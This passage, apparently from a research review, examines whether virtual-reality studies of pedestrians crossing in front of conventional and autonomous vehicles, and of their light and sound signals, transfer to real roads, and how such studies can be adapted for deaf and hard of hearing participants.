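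An older comparison found less agreement between virtual and real crossings. Mai (2017), in *Evaluation of PC-Based Virtual Reality as a Tool to Analyze Pedestrian Behavior*, filmed a crosswalk on a Californian campus and had 47 volunteers cross a virtual copy in an HTC Vive, a headset from 2016. Similar proportions of the two groups used the marked crossing, but walking speed differed significantly, as did the share of people who looked left and right before crossing. Mai hoped that wireless headsets and larger rooms would help. They might, but the volunteers also had no destination to reach, unlike the people on film.

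The newest comparison measures how people move, not when they decide to cross. In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 179 people of various ages walking normally, walking fast and running in a real setting, a spacious virtual one and a narrow virtual one. Speed, stride length and the straightness of the path differed between real and virtual crossings, but limb angles did not. Movement was badly distorted in the narrow space. Even in the spacious one, people walked straight for only about the first 2.8 m, and the researchers recommend limiting virtual walks to that distance. This limit is a problem for crossing studies because it can be shorter than the width of a single lane, which was 3.4 m in Xu's noise experiment.

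Gap decisions have received less recent attention. The comparisons described above all date from before the Varjo XR-4, the headset Xu and colleagues used, went on sale at the end of 2023. Their results come from older displays, and it is still unknown whether a sharper picture would bring virtual decisions closer to real ones.

### Older pedestrians in the laboratory and on the street

Wiczorek and Protzak (2022), in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, report a result that looks like the opposite of Feldstein and Dyszak's. They tested a walking frame that detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's arms as a reminder to stop and look. Twenty-three people aged 65 or over tried it in virtual reality with an HTC Vive headset, and another 26 used it on a 500 m route through quiet Berlin streets with 13 crossings.

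In virtual reality, participants stopped at the kerb an average of 2.2 times in 18 crossings with the system on and 1.6 times with it off, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.07). On the street, people stopped too rarely for the researchers to analyse, so they instead measured how long people took to approach the road. The system had no effect on approach time. Wiczorek and Protzak conclude that people behaved more safely in virtual reality. They suggest that the unfamiliar setting let participants reflect and follow the rule they had learnt, whereas on the street they acted out of habit.

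The researchers point out that the two parts differed in many other ways. Cars appeared in half of the virtual crossings, while the streets had little traffic. Traffic can't be the whole explanation, because people stopped about once in 18 virtual crossings even when no car came. The virtual device also never failed, while the real one missed 8% of the kerbs and sometimes vibrated for no reason.

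The results for head movements agree better. In both settings, people turned their heads more often with the system on, although the effect on the street was small (0.82 turns against 0.76) and not quite significant. The two studies' counts aren't comparable, because the virtual study also counted turns back to the front.

None of this contradicts the finding that people let virtual cars come too close. Wiczorek and Protzak did not measure gap acceptance, and a person can stop at the kerb and then walk into a gap that is too short.

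### Why the results disagree

Even excluding the studies of stopping and walking, findings still differ on whether virtual reality makes people bolder.

| Comparison | Same people in both settings? | Task | Decisions in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, headset | No | Step forward to accept a gap | More reluctant |
| Schneider and colleagues, CAVE | No | Step forward to accept a gap | Similar overall, but less sensitive to gap length |
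| Schwebel and colleagues, adults | Yes | Walk across the real road, step off a kerb in the simulator | Bolder |
| Feldstein and Dyszak | Yes | Step back at the last safe moment | Bolder |
| Bhagavathula and colleagues | Yes | State an intention | No significant difference |
| Angulo and colleagues | No | Walk across | No significant difference |

Distance compression can't explain every difference between virtual and real crossing decisions, because the time a car needs to arrive is its distance divided by its speed. If the virtual world looks uniformly compressed to 80% of its size, a car 40 m away travelling at 10 m/s seems to be 32 m away and travelling at 8 m/s, so it is still four seconds away. Compression matters only if people judge by distance instead of time, and then it should make them more careful. That fits the reluctance of Schneider and colleagues' headset group, but Feldstein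 and Dyszak's result goes in the opposite direction. Bhagavathula and colleagues found no significant difference in distance estimates.

Maruhn found that people judged distances better after walking naturally through a virtual scene than when they only stood in it. In stepping tasks, participants take only a single step at the kerb, so researchers could let them walk around the scene first.

There is more evidence that people have trouble judging virtual speeds. Feldstein describes an experiment in which Recarte and colleagues had people in a car judge when it would reach an obstacle, and later judge the same approaches on video. On video, the participants found it harder to tell speeds apart than distances. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half of their visual field, also lists poor perception of car speed as a limit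 of its simulator. People who can't judge speed have to rely on distance, which would produce the pattern that Feldstein and Dyszak found and that Schneider and colleagues saw in both simulators.

It is less clear whether virtual cars look too fast or too slow. Bhagavathula and colleagues' participants thought the virtual cars were faster than the real ones, while Schneider and colleagues think it more likely that their own participants underestimated the cars' speed. A simulator's error does depend on the speed the researcher picks. Acceptance of four-second gaps was 33 percentage points lower in the headset than on the track at 30 km/h, but only 12 points lower at 50 km/h, so testing a single speed can mislead researchers about the headset's accuracy.

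Low display resolution is a plausible reason for pedestrians' trouble judging speed in virtual reality. As a car approaches, its image grows, slowly at first. A car 1.8 m wide that is four seconds away at 50 km/h covers 1.9 degrees of the view and widens by about 0.5 degrees per second. The Vive Pro spreads 1,440 columns of pixels over roughly 110 degrees, or 13 per degree, so the car's image is about 24 pixels wide and initially widens by only six pixels per second. The Varjo XR-4 has 32 columns per degree on average, so the image widens by about 15 pixels per second.

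Resolution also limits how early people can start judging an approaching car. Schneider and colleagues calculate that people who could do this only within 100 m would have 12 seconds to watch a car at 30 km/h but 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. Low contrast may add to the problem, since several experiments in Feldstein's review found that it makes objects seem to move more slowly. If resolution is the main cause, the effect of speed should shrink in a sharper headset, which would be easy to test by showing the same virtual street in an old and a new headset.

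**Field of view and depth.** Schneider and colleagues cite work by Iryo-Asano and colleagues in which cars coming from the side seemed more dangerous in virtual reality, possibly because they appeared suddenly in the narrower view. The narrower view could have contributed to the reluctance that was specific to the headset, but it can't explain the late starts or the effect of speed, which also occurred in the CAVE. Stereoscopic vision can't explain them either, because they occurred both in the headset, which showed each eye its own picture, and in the CAVE, which did not.

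Evidence that a narrow field of view worsens judgements of time comes mainly from a much tighter restriction than VR headsets impose. Cavallo and Laurent, whose work Feldstein reviews, limited the field of view of people in a real car to about 10 degrees. The participants' estimates of when they would reach an obstacle became significantly worse, but a later analysis found a significant difference only among inexperienced drivers.

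Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in the headset were more cautious about crossing because they couldn't see their physical surroundings. A later experiment in the same project, summarised by the DFG, makes this explanation less likely. Thirteen people stood on the test track and watched virtual cars superimposed on live video of it. They knew where they were and there was no wall to hit, but they still accepted fewer gaps than people who faced real cars. The group was small, but the result suggests that the virtual cars or the headset made people cautious, rather than the laboratory.

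The absence of danger in virtual reality should make people bolder, because they know that the car can't hurt them. That fits Feldstein and Dyszak's results and those of the adults in Schwebel and colleagues' study, who took a real risk only at the real road. It doesn't fit the results of Schneider and colleagues' headset group, but their experiment was a poor test of the idea. Participants on the track never entered the lane in front of the second car, so they had little more to fear than the people in the simulators. The track participants even rated their decisions as safer and a collision as less likely than the simulator groups did.

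Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality may take longer to commit to any decision, which could reconcile their results with Feldstein and Dyszak's. The effect of this hesitation would depend on the task. If participants have to step forward to accept a gap, they would miss gaps and look cautious. If they have to step back to refuse one, they would let the car come closer and look reckless.

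The numbers partly support this idea. Feldstein and Dyszak's participants stepped back about 0.8 seconds closer to the car's arrival in the headset, while Schneider and colleagues' headset group started about 0.4 seconds late, a delay that would account for half of the difference. The idea does not explain why Schwebel and colleagues' adults chose shorter gaps in the simulator, although the switch from walking to stepping may alone have caused that. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, which would have the same people step forward and step back, both on a track and in a headset.

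Participants in all three of Schneider and colleagues' settings stepped instead of crossing, so this can't explain the differences between the settings. It does mean that the track figures don't measure how many gaps people would really walk into.

Schneider and colleagues tested different people in each group of 30, so a few unusually timid participants could noticeably lower a group's average. This makes their figures uncertain, especially at 50 km/h. It can't explain why the studies disagree about the direction of the difference, since Feldstein and Dyszak tested the same people twice and still found a large difference.

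The safest course is to treat the direction of the error as unknown for any new combination of task, speed and display.

### What each measure supports

The conclusions below apply to conventional cars and the equipment used in these studies. They cover absolute validity (whether values in virtual reality match those at a real road) and relative validity (whether results match in direction or order).

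| Measure | Absolute validity | Relative validity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaps accepted | Not supported for short and medium gaps; one close match where gaps were long | Supported for gap length, doubtful for car speed |
| Last moment at which crossing seems safe | Not supported: about 0.8 s later in the headset | Not supported for car speed |
| Crossing initiation time | Not supported: about 0.4 to 0.5 s late for medium gaps | Supported for car speed; not for gap length in the CAVE |
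| Post-encroachment time | Not supported in the CAVE; unproven in the headset | Supported for gap length, not for car speed |
| Walking speed | Mixed: one close match, two significant differences | Not established |
| Looking for traffic | Not supported | Weakly supported for the effect of a warning device |
| Stopping at the kerb | Not supported | Not supported |
| Perceived risk | Mixed | Not established |
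| Differences between people | Not supported | Supported: cautious people tend to be cautious in both settings |

People were more likely to accept longer gaps in every setting, but this is weak evidence that the simulators are valid, because people would probably do the same in a crude video game. The simulators did worst on car speed, which is a harder test. A headset study alone is therefore not enough to establish whether a lower speed limit would change how people cross.

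Maruhn reached a similar conclusion after also trying augmented reality and Google Cardboard, a cheap holder that turns a phone into a headset for use at home. All of these could be useful for studying pedestrians, but none had absolute validity. Oddly, participants at home rated their own behaviour as more realistic than those in the laboratory did, which is a reason not to accept such ratings as proof of validity.

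Subtracting 0.4 seconds from every starting time to correct for the delay in a headset would be wrong for a CAVE, where the delay grows with the gap, and nobody knows whether the correction holds for a newer display or for people over 35. A laboratory that needs real values has to measure its own error by testing the same participants on the same task on a track and in the simulator, with at least two car speeds. Most of the gaps should be between two and four seconds, because Schneider and colleagues' groups differed in that range and a mistake there would matter on a real road.

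## Whether findings about autonomous vehicles and their signals transfer to real ones

A simulator doesn't need to be as accurate for testing signals as for testing gap acceptance. If distances in the headset all look slightly wrong, the error affects trials with and without the signal alike, and the difference between them may still be right. It won't be right if the headset changes how much people need the signal. Someone who can't see a virtual car braking needs a green light more than someone at a real kerb who can see the car brake, so the experiment will overestimate how much the light helps on real roads.

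### A real crosswalk and its digital twin

The most direct test comes from Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues at the University of Alcalá in Spain. Their 2024 paper, *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, compared the behaviour of 18 people meeting a real AV at a crosswalk with behaviour in a digital twin, a full-scale virtual copy of the same crosswalk and car. For the virtual encounters, participants wore a Meta Quest 2 headset and walked in a space of 8 by 3 m.

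The car approached at 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and braked at a constant 0.9 or 1.8 m/s². The stopping distance, v²/(2a), is 38.6 m for gentle braking, which takes 9.3 seconds, and 19.3 m for hard braking, which takes 4.6 seconds. Participants waited with their backs to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 m away. Gentle braking therefore began almost as soon as they turned, and hard braking began 2.5 seconds after they turned.

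A light bar across the front of the car was on in half of the test trials. It started red and turned green after 30% of the braking distance, to show that the car was aware of the pedestrian and would stop if necessary. The green light came on nearly eight seconds before the car stopped with gentle braking, but less than four seconds before with hard braking, so it could save people only about half as much time when the car braked hard. Participants experienced each combination of braking and light once per setting, after a warm-up in which the car drove past.

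The table shows what changed when the light was on.

| Measure | Real crosswalk | Virtual crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Total time looking at the car | Shorter | Shorter |
| Time to decide, gentle braking | Shorter | Shorter |
| Time to decide, hard braking | No significant change | Shorter |
| Distance from the car at the decision, gentle braking | Larger | Larger |
| Distance from the car at the decision, hard braking | No significant change | Larger |
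| Strides in the four seconds around the decision, gentle braking | 2.54 to 3.29 | 2.22 to 2.53 |
| Strides in the four seconds around the decision, hard braking | 2.28 to 2.94 | 2.28 to 2.72 |
| Feeling of safety | Higher | Higher |

When the car braked gently, the light had the same effects in both settings, which is good evidence of relative validity. When it braked hard, the light led people to decide earlier only in the headset. Poor rendering of the braking could explain this. A car braking at 1.8 m/s² loses 6.5 km/h in the first second, which people at a real kerb can probably see. The simulator showed only 15 to 20 frames per second, so even before braking, the virtual car jumped about half a metre between frames.

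The evidence for a difference between the settings is weak, because a test with 18 people could easily miss a modest benefit at the real crosswalk. The stride counts even suggest the opposite difference, since the light added more strides at the real crosswalk than at the virtual one, but nobody tested whether that result was due to chance.

Martín Serrano and colleagues go further and conclude that people gave priority to the car's movement on the real road and to the light in virtual reality. They base this on a different measure in each setting. At the real crosswalk, people decided to cross when the car was further away if it braked gently without the light than if it braked hard with it. In virtual reality, people said they felt safer when the car braked hard with the light than when it braked gently without it.

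The distance result is partly a product of the braking itself. If someone always decided four seconds after turning round, regardless of how the car braked, the gently braking car would be about 13 m away and the hard-braking one about 9 m away. Decision time is a fairer measure. In both settings, people decided sooner with hard braking and the light than with gentle braking alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that pedestrians on a real road give more weight to a car's movement than to its signals.

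### Caution and curiosity in the headset

With the light off, people let the virtual car come closer than the real one before they decided to cross, and they felt less safe with the virtual car. Neither difference was significant with the light on. In all four conditions, they looked at the virtual car for longer, mostly while crossing, and walked slightly more slowly.

Martín Serrano and colleagues describe this behaviour as more cautious and more curious. By caution they mean a later decision, a shorter distance to the car, a lower feeling of safety and a stronger impression that the car was braking aggressively. In Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment, a shorter distance suggested boldness, because participants were indicating how long they would still cross in front of the car. Here the car was stopping for them, so a shorter distance meant that they had waited longer for proof that it would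 stop.

To measure the overall gap, the researchers used Fisher's method to combine the p-values for the four signs of caution into one. They report a certainty of 99.9% for gentle braking and 99.7% for hard braking when the light was off. Both figures are too high because Fisher's method assumes independent tests. Somebody who takes longer to decide automatically lets the car come closer, so the same hesitation counts twice. The reported certainty is also one minus the p-value, which is not the probability that people really were more cautious.

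Pedestrians may be more cautious in virtual reality than on the street, and this can happen with ordinary cars as well as autonomous ones. *Wait or cross?* reports that in Angulo and colleagues' comparison, people in the headset waited longer and chose larger gaps, with a critical gap of 7 seconds compared with 5.12 seconds on the street.

Curiosity is harder to establish as an explanation. Half of the participants had never worn a headset, so they may well have found a virtual car interesting. But they may also have kept watching because they couldn't tell whether it was still slowing down. The Quest 2 has no eye tracker, so the researchers presumably inferred gaze from head movements and recordings. Some of the difference could come from measuring gaze differently in the two settings.

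Distance and safety differed between the settings mainly when the light was off. One possible reason is that the researchers had told participants beforehand what the light meant. Someone who has learnt that green means "I will stop" may take an unlit bar as a warning. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* notes that researchers have paid very little attention to this effect of an unlit signal.

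The effect could be stronger in a headset if the bar is easier to see there. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues suggest in *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions*, a paper on the virtual half of the experiment, that participants felt safer with the light because it was so visible in the virtual scene. The researchers also noticed that many people waited for the car to stop completely when it braked hard with the bar unlit. If the unlit bar worried people, the comparison overstates what a manufacturer would gain by adding a light to a car that has none. A separate group that never saw or heard about the light would provide a better baseline.

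The real car also had a backup driver in front and a supervisor in the back for safety. Participants who noticed them might have trusted the car more because a person could intervene, which would partly explain why participants felt safer at the real crosswalk.

### Video, virtual reality and a hidden driver

Researchers can study encounters with AVs on a real road more cheaply with a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human drives a vehicle that appears to drive itself. In *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020) showed the same kinds of driving to 34 people at a real road, 37 in virtual reality and 46 on video. The video group watched films of both the real and the virtual car.

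The car either yielded to the pedestrian or went first, and it did each in a clear way and an ambiguous way. Participants pressed a button when they recognised which it would do.

| Result | Wizard of Oz | Virtual reality | Video of the real car | Video of the virtual car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the car clearly giving way | 0% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Misread the car ambiguously giving way | 77% | 30% | 62% | 64% |
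| Misread the car clearly going first | 3% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Misread the car ambiguously going first | 71% | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| Time to recognise the car clearly giving way | 4.1 s | 4.5 s | 5.3 s | 5.6 s |
| Time to recognise the car clearly going first | 3.3 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s | 4.4 s |

People recognized what the car was doing more slowly in virtual reality than at the real road, and more slowly still on video. Across all four kinds of driving, they took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds longer in the headset and 1.1 to 2.3 seconds longer on video than at the road. When the car behaved clearly, hardly anyone misread it in the headset or at the road.

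The results agreed much less when the car drove ambiguously. People misread the real car far more often than the virtual one, so a designer who relied on the headset would have underestimated the confusion. The simulation can't be the only reason, because people who watched a film of the real car also made fewer than half as many mistakes as people at the road when the car ambiguously indicated that it would go first. Age may have contributed, since participants averaged 41 at the road and 27 in virtual reality. A human driver also can't repeat an approach as exactly as software can. Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles*, examined how well a driver hidden by a seat cover followed set trajectories. They found that 98% of pedestrians understood the car's intentions, so hiding the driver (the Wizard of Oz method) doesn't in itself confuse people.

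The most dangerous mistake is to cross in front of a car after wrongly expecting it to stop. When the car went first but behaved ambiguously, 23% of the judgements at the real road involved this mistake, compared with 16% in virtual reality and 22% and 16% for the two videos. These figures are much closer together than the totals because most of the people who misread the real car said they would have waited anyway.

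In virtual reality, Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler asked participants to respond to the car both by pressing a button and by walking. When the car was going first but its behaviour was ambiguous, 15 of the 37 participants misread it when pressing the button, but only two did when crossing. Pressing a button encourages an early guess, whereas someone about to walk in front of a car can wait for better evidence. The researchers couldn't check this at the real road because, for safety reasons, they did not let participants cross there.

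### Sound and pitch on a real vehicle

Five experiments in Bindschädel's Freiburg thesis *Evaluation of communication between automated vehicles and pedestrians* (2023) include a clear case of a signal that worked in virtual reality but failed on a real vehicle. The signal was active pitch, in which the car deliberately tips its body forwards or backwards. In virtual reality, active pitch and a visual eHMI each shortened the time people took to decide, and the two worked best together. In a Wizard of Oz experiment with a real vehicle, an eHMI and a sound sped up crossing decisions, but three pitch movements had no effect.

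A manufacturer that had tested only in virtual reality might have spent money on a suspension feature that pedestrians ignore on real cars. Real cars already dip at the front when they brake, so people may not notice an extra dip. The same dip would be much more noticeable on a virtual car without natural body movement. Measuring the pitch angle of both cars during ordinary braking would show whether this explains the difference.

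Xu's group found no such benefit from speech or a bell in virtual reality, but the headsets may not be the reason. Xu's noise experiment added the bell or voice to cars that already signalled in other ways, whereas Bindschädel tested a sound as an alternative to the other signals. Many of Xu's participants were also deaf or hard of hearing, so an average for the whole group could hide a benefit to those who heard the sounds well.

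A spoken message also takes time to finish, while a short tone can be understood at once, but this difference can't explain the result for the bell. It is more likely that other signals were present or that the sound was hard to hear, and neither explanation depends on whether the car is virtual. Playing the same sound at the same loudness, with no other signal, on a test track and in a headset would show whether the setting matters.

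### Whether signals matter as much on the street

Whether AVs should have these signals at all is a key point of contention, according to Eisele (2025) in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*. The case for them rests partly on ratings, which have improved consistently with both real and virtual vehicles. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, put a light band on a Wizard of Oz car and let people walk all the way across the road. The band was off, lit steadily to show that the car was driving itself, or changing to show that it would give way. People felt safer and trusted the car more with the changing light than with the steady light or no light. They also started to cross earlier.

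The steady light is the closest of the three to the cyan lamps American regulators proposed in 2026. People started later with it than with the changing light. In a virtual reality experiment with 62 people, a static signal likewise had no effect on crossing decisions compared with an ordinary vehicle. So researchers seem able to use virtual reality to distinguish signals that give pedestrians useful information from those that don't.

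Similar ratings across test methods are weaker evidence that findings transfer to real streets than they appear. *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2021) compared three presentations of the same eHMI with 42 participants: real-world virtual reality, computer-generated virtual reality and ordinary video. The real-world version gave people a stronger sense of presence, but neither user experience nor trust in the AV differed significantly. This may mean that trust ratings transfer well between methods, or that people give a helpful-looking light much the same rating however they see it. In the second case, the ratings would be a poor guide to how people would respond on a real street.

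The opposing view is that pedestrians mainly watch how the car moves. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, 24 people on a closed road met an ordinary car and a Wizard of Oz car with a fake driver in the driver's seat. The car's apparent automation did not significantly change their critical gap, just as a distracted driver made no significant difference in Qi and Menozzi's virtual experiment. If pedestrians barely react to a missing or distracted driver, a light meant to replace the driver's glance may add little.

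Studies disagree on whether a vehicle's signals make people start to cross earlier. Lau and colleagues suggest that virtual reality may be responsible, because many of the earlier studies used it and virtual lights may not look as bright as real ones. But the studies they review also disagree when the vehicle is real. Loew and colleagues found earlier crossings with a light band, while Faas and colleagues found no significant difference. A simulator study by Dietrich and colleagues also found no difference between signals, although people started earlier after receiving instructions.

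The car's braking may explain the results better than the setting does. Faas and colleagues' car slowed from 30 km/h to a stop over 18 m, which requires about 1.9 m/s². This is almost the same as the hard braking at Alcalá's real crosswalk, where the light also didn't lead people to decide significantly earlier. The light did have that effect there when the car braked at 0.9 m/s², which is much harder to see. If braking is the explanation, a light would help most when the car's movement leaves people in doubt, as Dey and colleagues concluded from another experiment, which Martín Serrano and colleagues cite. Two experiments with non-significant results can't establish this, but a laboratory could test it by using several rates of braking.

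Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. A signal can reassure pedestrians in front of almost any stopping car but make them start crossing sooner only in front of some. The usual laboratory scene, with one car and an otherwise empty street, probably exaggerates both effects because participants have nothing else to look at. TU Dresden's *Successful defense of Daniel Eisele's phD thesis* (2025) reports from Eisele's five experiments that eHMIs support communication effectively, but that context strongly influences how people interpret them.

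### Learning, other people and bad weather

An experiment that lasts an hour mostly measures people's first encounters with a signal. People can learn a simple signal quickly. Lau and colleagues cite work by Avsar and colleagues in which participants understood a light band correctly after three encounters at most. However, people's responses can keep changing after they learn what a signal means. In a field experiment with three sessions, 21 people pressed a handheld button when they felt safe to cross. With experience, they felt safe closer to a yielding AV if it displayed its status, what it had perceived and its intention to yield. A single session could therefore underestimate a signal's eventual effect.

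Feeling safe closer to the car is an improvement only if the car reliably stops. In another experiment, participants who repeatedly met AVs that never yielded also soon adapted and crossed faster. Researchers can't use a simulator in which the car always gives way to infer what people will learn over weeks, because that will depend on how real cars behave.

A car that stops for one pedestrian may also show its "walk" signal to another whom it hasn't detected. None of the 31 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed had several pedestrians interacting with one vehicle. Feng and colleagues later put two real participants 4 m apart in the same virtual street, where each saw the other as an avatar with a head and shoulders. A second person's presence changed how people moved across the road, and where the two stood affected how long the person further from the car waited.

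The design makes it difficult to say how much of this was due to the presence of another person. Everyone completed 12 crossings alone before the six in pairs, so they had more practice by then. The signals also came on only when the car was 5.6 m from the first pedestrian. At the car's low speed, that was less than two seconds before it stopped, which left little time for the signal to speed up a decision. Feng and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conventional traffic on large screens, in which pairs often crossed in the same gap without being told to. On a busy pavement, the first person to step out may influence the others more than a light does.

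When several cars signal at once, a pedestrian also has to work out which message comes from which car and whether all of them will stop. In an early test of this problem, 40 people in a virtual shared space faced AVs approaching from both sides, and signals from a light band around the vehicle or through augmented reality still improved their crossings. However, two cars that both signal are an easier case than a street where one car signals, the next has no display and a third is turning.

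Weather and glare are harder to reproduce than traffic. In direct sun, a bright bumper and reflections from the paint make a real light strip harder to see. A headset can't reproduce the brightness of sunlight, so it has to show the strip and the sunny street within a limited brightness range, and the software may make the strip stand out far more than it would outdoors. Martín Serrano and colleagues recommend adjusting the brightness of the virtual light to match the real one. A laboratory could do this by measuring how much brighter the strip is than the bumper around it, both on the real car in sunshine and through the headset's lenses. Rain needs a separate check because wet roads reflect coloured lights from every vehicle. The Alcalá experiment took place on a clear, sunny day, so it can't show how people would respond in rain.

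### Observing pedestrians around real AVs

Field observations avoid many of these problems, because people on the street have their own reasons for crossing and no instructions about a light. Researchers have begun to move in that direction. *Understanding the Headless Rider* tested a working display on an automated shuttle with 30 participants in mixed urban traffic, where few researchers had evaluated such displays. *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* used a Wizard of Oz vehicle in real traffic to study encounters with turning vehicles, which most virtual crossings leave out.

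Recordings of actual AVs can go further, if researchers analyse more than the moment when somebody steps off the kerb. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) treats a crossing between junctions as a sequence of small decisions about speed. It uses discrete choice models, which estimate the probability that a person chooses one option over others. In the basic version, each option i has a score V, and

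P(i) = exp(V_i) / (the sum of exp(V) over all the options)

The options might be to speed up, keep the same pace or slow down, and each option's score can depend on the car's distance and speed. The 2026 paper uses ResLogit models, which add a correction learnt by a neural network to these scores.

Researchers could use the same analysis to test a simulator. They could fit one model to pedestrians near real AVs and another to participants in a virtual copy of the street, then compare how strongly each group responds to the car's distance and speed. If people in the headset respond less to braking, the virtual scene is probably giving them too little information about movement. Researchers would also need to compare similar crossings by people with similar experience, because someone who walks in front of a robotaxi every morning may respond differently from a first-time participant in a laboratory.

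Observation alone can't isolate the effect of a signal, because cars with a display may also brake differently, drive in different neighbourhoods or meet different pedestrians. A robotaxi company could isolate it by switching the display on in a random half of the encounters where its cars yield to pedestrians, while keeping the driving the same. Vehicles with a roof display, such as Waymo's Jaguars, already have the equipment. The car's sensors could record when people start to cross and how far away the car is, and researchers could then repeat the encounters in a headset to see whether the signal has the same effect.

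## Adapting the study for deaf and hard of hearing participants

Many deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people communicate with drivers when they cross roads. A simulated street has to allow this, or the experiment will take away one of their usual methods of crossing. The session also needs changes, from the consent form to the final interview, because most laboratory procedures rely on speech.

### Crossing and injuries on real roads

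Pecchini and Giuliani (2015), in *Street-Crossing Behavior of People with Disabilities*, asked people with various disabilities to cross at crosswalks without traffic lights. They measured how long each person waited at the kerb and used survival analysis to estimate how likely someone still waiting was to set off in the next moment. Wheelchair users found crossing particularly hard, while people with hearing loss showed "unexpected versatility". Xu and colleagues add that the deaf and hard of hearing pedestrians were often apprehensive about starting to cross, and used eye contact and gestures to secure their right of way.

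These methods could not work in Xu and colleagues' first experiment. The cars with a virtual driver never stopped, whatever the participant did. The AV yielded after the participant stepped onto a strip of pavement by the road, so participants did not need to do anything else to make it yield. The software therefore largely determined the waiting time at the kerb, the measure Pecchini and Giuliani used.

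The gaze data can't show whether DHH participants looked for a driver's face, because the researchers marked only the light strip, the display and the rest of the AV. Marking every vehicle's windscreen as a separate area of interest would show this, and a camera in the room would record any waving. To simulate drivers responding to gestures, an assistant could watch the participant and, when they raise a hand, press a key that makes a human-driven car brake. Participants would also need to see their own hands, which they couldn't in either of the group's experiments. The researchers then have to decide whether the AV recognises gestures too, and tell participants.

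The danger of real roads for DHH pedestrians is harder to estimate. *The epidemiology of injury among adolescents with hearing loss* (Gür, Kilinc and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 218 teenagers. According to its summary, 46% had been in an accident of some kind, and injuries happened at school as well as in traffic. Xu and colleagues, however, cite the survey as showing that almost half had been in a traffic accident. Of the traffic injuries, 42.9% happened to pedestrians. Even if every accident had happened in traffic, only about 20% of the teenagers (0.46 × 0.429) would have been injured as pedestrians.

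*Behaviours of adolescents towards safety measures at school and in traffic* allows a rough comparison with Turkish high school students in general. Of 481 students, 12.5% said they had been injured in traffic and 18.9% at school. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 18.9% and 31.4% had been injured in at least one setting. The 46% among teenagers with hearing loss is about 1.5 to 2.4 times as high, although the two surveys may have defined accidents differently.

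Teenagers with worse hearing loss had higher odds of injury in Gür and colleagues' survey (odds ratio 3.39), but the confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 8.99, so the increase could be tiny or very large. Lundälv, cited by Xu and colleagues, reports a higher risk for pedestrians with moderate hearing loss and attributes it to difficulty telling where a sound comes from. Someone who hears a car and looks the wrong way may be in more danger than someone who never relies on sound. A simulator can reproduce this difficulty in locating sounds only if its sounds come from specific directions and participants hear them as they would outdoors.

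Hearing also helps people judge what a car is doing and when it will arrive. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of autonomous vehicles*, participants said that noise told them whether a vehicle was approaching and whether it was speeding up or slowing down. They relied on it more in back streets, and one mentioned a crossing just after a bend. The street in Xu and colleagues' study was straight, with no parked cars or trees to hide the traffic, so participants could see every car without hearing it first. Adding a bend or a parked van would create the situation in which hearing loss probably matters most.

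Oberfeld, Wessels and Büttner (2022), in *Overestimated time-to-collision for quiet vehicles*, combined the sight and sound of approaching vehicles in virtual reality and found that people overestimated how long quiet vehicles would take to arrive. The experiment varied the vehicle's loudness, not the listener's hearing, so it doesn't show that deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people make the same mistake. Someone who has never used engine noise to judge arrival times may not be affected by its absence. But the result does mean that the volume setting can change how hearing participants cross, and therefore how much they differ from the DHH group.

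### Recruitment and consent

Xu's group recruited participants through posters, social media, charities and word of mouth. Smashing Magazine's *How To Design For (And With) Deaf People* (2025) points out that deaf people do not always see themselves as disabled, and may regard themselves as a cultural and linguistic minority. Some might therefore not respond to a poster inviting "disabled pedestrians" to take part.

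DHH people can also help to design the study. Hersh, Ohene-Djan and Naqvi (2010), in *Investigating road safety issues and deaf people in the United Kingdom*, found that very little research had asked deaf people about their experience of road safety. Before building their virtual street, Xu and colleagues held two online focus groups, one centred on deafness and one on milder hearing loss. They asked participants beforehand what adjustments they needed, switched on live transcripts, and provided the deaf group with two British Sign Language (BSL) interpreters, whom signers could keep pinned to their screens. For the noise experiment, the researchers also piloted the street with eight people, one of whom had severe hearing loss in both ears. A tester with hearing loss can notice that a sound is too quiet, but a pilot also needs a signer to check whether the instructions work in BSL.

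A consent form in English may be hard to follow for someone whose first language is British Sign Language (BSL). Researchers can film a BSL version and send it a few days before the session, so that people can replay it and prepare questions. RNID, a British charity for people with hearing loss, offered its survey *Have your say on public transport accessibility* (2026) in BSL and accepted BSL answers to the open questions. If researchers film participants' answers in BSL, the consent form has to cover the recording. Facial expressions are part of BSL grammar, so blurring a signer's face would remove part of what they said.

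Researchers should record the hearing level of each ear, because people's descriptions of their hearing don't always match it. Xu's group let participants identify themselves as hearing or as deaf or hard of hearing (DHH). In the first experiment, the DHH group included two people with mild loss in one ear and one with moderate loss in one ear, all with normal hearing in the other ear. In the noise experiment, one person with mild loss in one ear and another with moderate loss in one ear were in the hearing group. Identity is still worth recording, since it may be related to how someone communicates and crosses roads. With both measures, researchers can check whether moving participants like these to the other group changes the results.

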